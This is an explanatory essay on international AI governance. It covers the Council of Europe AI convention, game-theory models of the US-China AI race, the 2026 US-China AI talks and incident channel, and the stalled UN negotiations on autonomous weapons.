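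A signature only shows that a government intends to join. To be bound by the convention, a country must ratify it, which usually requires its parliament's approval. The convention comes into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. In the United States, ratification requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting.

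Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The rules apply fully to public authorities, but each government can choose whether to apply them to private companies or take other measures instead. Governments can also exempt activities that protect national security. The convention does not create a court or provide for fines.

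Although the treaty is binding, the negotiators weakened its text. The United States wanted companies left out unless a government chose to include them, the EU wanted them covered, and the two sides compromised on a flexible clause. A strict clause might have lost the American signature, but the United States has not ratified the treaty under Trump, so the concession has achieved very little.

Britain's Labour government signed the convention, which is legally binding, five months before it refused to sign the non-binding declaration in Paris. This also suggests that it did not refuse out of concern about legal obligations.

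### What a signature would have changed

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit declaration, but their signatures would not have required any company to do anything differently. The clearest evidence is that the Biden administration had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and neither gave anyone a way to object when the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office.

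A signature can still matter if it starts work that continues after the summit. The Carnegie Endowment reports that its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group, sees real but incomplete achievements in the network of AI safety institutes, the UN panel and laboratories' serious attention to testing. He compares them to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and argues that such progress tends to look messy while it is happening.

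The comparison is fair in that a weak first text need not be a failure. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, with no limits on the chemicals, and agreed on binding limits two years later. But the ozone agreements became stricter over time, while the AI declarations have become weaker. The Seoul promises fit Cuéllar's argument better, because California and the EU later made published safety frameworks, or something close to them, a legal requirement for the largest developers. Both acted through their own legislatures, without needing the agreement of 90 governments.

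The refusals in Paris therefore probably did little harm in themselves. The greater loss was that governments stopped using the summits to work on thresholds for severe risks, which they had said at Seoul they would define. A common threshold would have given legislators something specific to write into law. The American change of policy made agreeing on one much harder, but France and India had their own reasons for choosing other subjects. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, the year Burnham hopes to win the G20's support for his Manchester Compact.

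## Rivalry between the United States and China

Opponents of American AI rules often argue that China would ignore such rules, so American restraint would only give China the lead. Ted Cruz cited the race with China when he blocked Mark Warner's safety bill, and Mike Johnson did the same when he argued against a moratorium. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute used the argument against the 2025 statement on banning superintelligence, warning that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

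Some people treat the rivalry as a reason to develop AI faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended pursuing human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It also discusses the argument of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a healthy lead is good for safety because the leading country can use part of it to take extra precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader does use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

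Aschenbrenner's point also weakens the case against modest rules. If the United States is six months ahead and a testing rule delays it by two weeks in total, it is still five and a half months ahead. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against audits or incident reports. Cruz nevertheless used it against a bill that contained no pause.

### The race as a game

Suppose each country can either restrain its AI development or race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the country choosing between the rows.

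| | Other country restrains | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, racing is always better. Let *p* be the probability that the other country shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is one point more whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between AI companies, and goodwill does not change which choice is better.

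Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a country that builds AI in a hurry may lose control of it. The expected value of racing is then 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better if 3*p* > *p* + 1, which means that *p* has to be above 50%. A country that is 60% sure its rival will show restraint can expect 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, while one that is 40% sure can expect 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing. If racing alone were worth 2.5, restraint would be better only if the country was more than two-thirds sure.

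*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2025), calls this second game a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. In either case, neither country gains by changing course alone.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view. It calculates a country's security by multiplying its rival's AI capability by the intensity of the rivalry, then subtracting the result from the country's own capability. If the intensity is 1 and both countries start at 10, each has a security of 0. A country that pauses while its rival advances to 12 falls to −2. Under this formula, pausing alone always reduces a country's security, but the formula leaves out the risk of an accident. The paper assumes that states treat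 being dominated as an immediate risk and losing control of AI as a distant one, and its conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

Roussel and colleagues reintroduce the risk of an accident in a model where a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts everyone. In an extreme case, a country would certainly lose by pausing and certainly win by racing. If a safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the harm from the catastrophe. Racing is then better than pausing unless the catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. If losing is worth 0.3, perhaps because the loser shares in new medicines, that threshold drops to 3.7.

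Anyone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction will put *C* far above either number. Someone who considers such a catastrophe science fiction will put the risk near zero, and the value of *C* will not matter to them. Two governments that agree on every fact about each other can therefore still expect different payoffs from the same choices.

In the full model, the two countries are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. If one is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other takes the chance to race. Confidence that superintelligence is possible also encourages racing, so rapid progress can make both the danger and the prospect of superintelligence seem more real. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is rising, which would favour a moratorium. But they mostly cite open letters and polls of Americans, which are weak evidence of what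 Xi Jinping believes. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium.

### What verification would change

Being able to detect racing can make restraint the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version where racing alone is worth 4, a country might have a 50% chance of catching a cheating rival early enough to join the race on equal terms, which is worth 1 to each country. Cheating on a country that restrains itself is then worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 for keeping the agreement, and restraining while the rival cheats is worth 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice for a country that is more than 50% sure its rival will also restrain itself. If the chance of detection is 80%, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

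*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns, without giving numbers, that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. It proposes six layers of checks so that one can make up for weaknesses in another. Inspectors would probably begin with hardware, because training a frontier model requires very many specialised chips in large buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that they could count the chips in each data centre and exempt centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. But developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so several small exempt centres might together do what the agreement forbids. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.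 Verification by counting chips might therefore stop working after some years.

### Official talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and included no way to verify compliance. When Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they agreed on a trade truce but did not set up a dialogue on AI.

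Contact increased in 2026:

| Date and place | What happened on AI |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it |
| 20 September, New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security |
| 23 to 25 September, Washington | The two presidents agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
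| 19 November, Shenzhen | According to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued for AI talks with China because Washington can use them to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. That reason applies even for someone who believes firmly in the AI race with China.

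The September meeting in New York was part of a round of trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms that AI is now part of the regular trade consultations. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks, although China has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. Separating the two issues was the reverse of issue linkage. The dispute over technology had taken up part of the Geneva meeting, but the two sides set it aside in New York and made some progress.

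The White House and the Chinese State Council described the September agreement in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They differ mainly in their name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI".

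Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but later in the interview he spoke of "major" military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

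### When to pick up the phone

The incident channel is the most concrete result of 2026, but the governments have not announced what counts as a serious incident. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements also did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

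According to Wang Zhiyuan (2026), writing on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the main point still in dispute is who decides which AI incidents are serious, and China insists that the definition be mutual. Wang summarises a CNN report about a case from the spring of 2026, in which American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst rejected the finding. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, this was a dangerous AI incident between the two countries even though no AI had escaped or attacked anything, and reporting it would have required the United States to disclose an embarrassing mistake.

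The United States and China are exploring an alert system for AI safety, but their experience with earlier hotlines is discouraging. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks the system can be useful without trust because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the system would do little to reduce competition between companies, which have no part in it.

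### Distillation and export controls

The two governments kept talking during three disputes in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is cheaper than developing one from scratch. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

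Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

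The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models is hard to reconcile with the argument that slowing American AI development would help China win the race. If Chinese companies keep up largely by copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, and China would gain less from it than opponents of AI rules fear. That fear is better founded if copying matters little, but then the complaint about copying is less serious.

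On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could serve that aim and also keep valuable technology in China.

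The third dispute was over chips. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022, but Chinese companies had legally avoided the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A new American rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times (2026), reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to computing power abroad.

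Chip controls appear to slow China, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap between the two sides makes them less likely to race recklessly. But a country that believes its rival is trying to hold it back permanently will value winning more, which makes racing more attractive. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

American policy has also been inconsistent. The government still lets Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-best class of AI chip, under licence, though Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently treated AI as a race. If the government thought the race was decisive enough to rule out safety standards, it would presumably not sell China the chips.

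### How China regulates AI

China had binding national rules on generative AI before the United States or the European Union, although the race argument usually assumes that China lets its companies do as they like. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. No American federal law requires an assessment before release. China also began requiring companies to label AI-generated content in September 2025, eleven months before the equivalent European duty began to apply.

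China regulates AI heavily, but its rules have a different purpose from California's or Warner's and are not mainly about catastrophic risk. The 2023 measures require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", and much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot may tell people. The measures don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, although some of the worst accidents could begin with such models. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) discusses the loss of human control, but it is guidance rather than law.

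China has made international proposals too. Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for human control of AI, risk-based testing, and equal access for developing countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. These proposals also suit China's interests, since the 2023 initiative opposes technological barriers, which would include American chip controls. American proposals are self-interested as well, and any agreement between the two rivals will have to serve the interests of both.

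It is also uncertain whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be, because neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, though both governments tightened their controls that autumn. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies did much of the lobbying. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, but one company's plan is not national policy. However, China could change course quickly if it became convinced that the United States was racing.

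### Ideology, security or verification

Ideology affects the rivalry mainly by shaping what each side expects to happen if the other wins. Dario Amodei, who wants a slowdown, still wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" for the world. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues find this fear reasonable but add that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union were at least as far apart ideologically and still agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, so hostility between systems of government cannot by itself explain why AI safety measures have been blocked or delayed.

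Nuclear arms treaties worked partly because satellites could count missile silos. Neither government has offered the other a limit on frontier models, which may be because both know that AI is much harder to count. Since no limit has been proposed, verification can hardly be what has stopped an agreement so far. According to Bessent, the two presidents did make a promise about military decisions, even though it would also be very hard to check from outside.

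Security competition best explains the record. Both governments have accepted talks, alerts and statements of principle, which don't limit their capabilities, but neither has given up anything that might help it get ahead. Trump cited the American lead as his reason for avoiding guardrails, not doubt about whether China would keep a promise. He seems to think the best outcome is for the United States to race alone. Better inspections would make restraint safer for a president who already wanted it, but one who doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to ask for them.

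Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Defining a serious AI incident would not slow AI development in either country, so if they cannot agree even on that, mistrust must be blocking agreement as well as the fear of falling behind.

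## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Anything Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen applies only to their two countries. Governments have been discussing rules for all countries' autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since November 2013. Such weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This definition covers a drone that a soldier sends over a hill to find and hit tanks without further human approval, but not one that a pilot steers into a tank.

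On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in these talks agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be binding, although most had wanted to start negotiating a treaty.

### One objection among 128

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which countries add protocols on particular weapons. The latest of its five protocols, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). This makes each of the 128 members a veto player in Tsebelis's terms.

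If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that nobody would object would be about 28%. If each had a 95% chance, the chance of no objection would be about 0.1%. Real governments don't decide independently, and a small country rarely wants to be the only one objecting. The rule therefore mostly helps countries that are powerful enough not to mind objecting alone.

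The CCW's members have still agreed on bans by consensus. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had put them into wide use. The United States, Russia and China all later joined that protocol. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, which made the weapons easy to give up.

### From principles to a rolling text

Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to all members and also works by consensus. In 2019 the members endorsed its eleven guiding principles, which did not require any army to change anything. They confirmed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain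 responsible for using weapons because a machine cannot be held to account.

Many countries wanted the December 2021 conference to start negotiating a treaty. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct earlier that month, and Russia and India also saw no need for a treaty. The conference told the experts only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2022 the members asked the group to "intensify" this work, and in 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this a "carefully crafted formula". This wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document.

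That document was the "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a first version from November 2024 and several revisions from 2025. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

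The report included an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia had many of the safeguards deleted on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Xinhua. The investigation drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The deleted provisions would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, ethical considerations to play a part in their use, and a person to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The two countries each had around ten lawyers at the talks, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

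American opposition to the safeguards themselves does not easily explain the deletions, because a Pentagon directive from 2023 contained similar provisions, including one on human judgement in the use of such weapons. But in June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. A government can revise its own directive whenever it likes, but other countries could quote an international text against it, even if the text were non-binding.

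### The last night in Geneva

Seven supporters of a treaty, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, came to the November conference proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years. In October, fifty countries, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

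On the first day, Russia blocked the conference's agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The main struggle was over what the expert group should do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with the news reports.

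| Time | Proposed task for 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with all the main parts in square brackets, meaning that nobody had agreed to them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
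| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Treaty supporters made nearly all the concessions because they needed a decision, while Russia was content with existing law and could wait.

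The supporters also had a veto and could have refused the final text. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had urged them in advance to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. But refusing would have left the expert group without a new mandate and committed the supporters to starting again somewhere else, so a veto was much less useful to them than to governments that were content with the existing situation.

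Diplomats and campaigners disagree about how useful the two years will be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The experts now have to produce an instrument rather than a list of possible elements, and they start with an agreed definition. However, either Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming binding in 2028, and until then both can say that talks are under way.

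### The votes in New York

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily every year since 2023 in the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block them. The latest vote in the table was in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every UN member.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
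| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 97% |
| Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 98% |
| Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 96% |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 97% |

Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the first resolution in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). India abstained in 2024, and China abstained both years. The United States did not oppose either resolution or abstain, but in October 2026 it voted no, as did Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

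These votes are weak evidence that 163 states want a treaty, because Assembly resolutions are not binding and the early ones asked for little. The 2023 text requested a report on countries' views, and the 2024 one set up informal consultations, as Klare (2024) reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The 2026 text called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. A better measure is the count by Stop Killer Robots at the November conference, where 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are members of the CCW, they make up 77% of it, enough for a two-thirds majority. The count comes from campaigners, and "open to" could cover some lukewarm governments, but the majority would remain even if the count were too high by a dozen.

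The best evidence that the decision rule matters comes from another treaty. In March 2013 a UN conference on the arms trade, which also needed consensus, failed because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The governments and their arguments were the same as a week earlier, but the General Assembly did not need consensus. Under a two-thirds rule, governments in Geneva would very probably have started treaty negotiations in 2026, and perhaps earlier.

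But a vote could not have made the United States or Russia join the resulting treaty. Defenders of consensus, including India, argue that the CCW is valuable because the main military powers take part, and that those powers might leave if others could outvote them.

### Ethics, definitions and military advantage

Some of the disagreement is about ethics. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On this view, a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. The United States has argued in the talks that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Suppose human operators hit the wrong target in 5 strikes out of 100 and an autonomous system in 3. Someone who cares only about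 the number of victims would choose the machine, but better data won't settle the disagreement because some people object to machines making the decision at all.

Russia's stated reason is that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the interests of defence. The legal argument has some merit, since a commander who launches a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is already breaking the law. Most governments in the talks answer that the law was not designed for automated targeting. If a drone picks the wrong target three hours after launch, for example, it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or nobody is to blame.

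Russia's argument doesn't fully explain its actions in November. The "framework protocol" proposed on Friday would mainly have codified existing law, which should not have troubled a government that thinks the law is sufficient. The text left room for new rules "where appropriate", so Russia had some reason for caution. But it also rejected later versions that might not have bound it to anything.

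Definitions were a serious obstacle for years. A broad definition of autonomous weapons would include the guns on many warships that, once switched on, shoot down incoming missiles without human approval, and no navy will give these up. China supports a binding ban, when conditions are ripe, on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines these very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it described them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that learn to do more than people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would affect almost no real ones. All the members accepted a common definition in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so definitions were no longer the main problem when the conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations eleven weeks later.

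That leaves military advantage, which probably explains most of the deadlock. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio signals, and a drone that loses its link to its pilot is useless unless it can finish the attack alone. Countries that expect to fight under these conditions don't want to give up that ability. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among those that abstained in the Assembly in 2024. These countries share few of Russia's political views, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and the others fear a war with it.

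The American position has also been fairly stable. The United States preferred a voluntary code in 2021, under Joe Biden, and voluntary norms in 2026, under Donald Trump. Løvold reports that, ahead of the November conference, it wanted open-ended "discussions" instead of negotiations. The change of president altered its votes in New York and perhaps its view of particular safeguards, but Biden's government had not accepted treaty negotiations either.

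### Treaties without the major powers

Løvold concludes that countries serious about regulating AI weapons will have to do so outside the CCW. Groups of willing states have regulated other weapons this way twice before.

| | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the CCW | Restrictions but no ban, May 1996 | No mandate to negotiate a ban, November 2006 |
| Country that started separate talks | Canada | Norway |
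| Ban signed | December 1997 | December 2008 |
| Members in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major powers that never joined | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

Each treaty took about two years, roughly as long as the Geneva experts now have to write a text that may not be binding. The landmine negotiators could decide by a two-thirds majority. They refused the exceptions that the United States requested, including one for Korea, and the United States did not sign.

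The landmine ban has had more effect than the number of countries outside it would suggest. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, the legal trade has nearly disappeared, and the United States used almost no mines in the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. The ban has had less effect on countries that feel threatened. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the danger from Russia. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions, which most of its NATO allies had banned.

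Supporters of a ban have also used the consensus rule to block a weaker measure. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India backed a CCW protocol that would have prohibited only older cluster munitions. About fifty countries, many of them members of a stricter treaty, blocked it because it would have made newer cluster munitions look legitimate.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably achieve less than the landmine ban. Anyone who finds a mine can see what it is, but a software update may let a piloted drone work alone without changing how it looks. Outsiders would have trouble proving a violation, which would make it harder to shame the country responsible. Autonomy also matters more to the major powers than landmines did. But France, Germany and Italy make and export weapons, and if they joined, their companies would have to build human control into what they sell.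 That seems more worthwhile than two more years of talks that any member can block, even if it would not restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons first.

The General Assembly could also open treaty negotiations by a vote, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016. Countries adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons within seven months, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.
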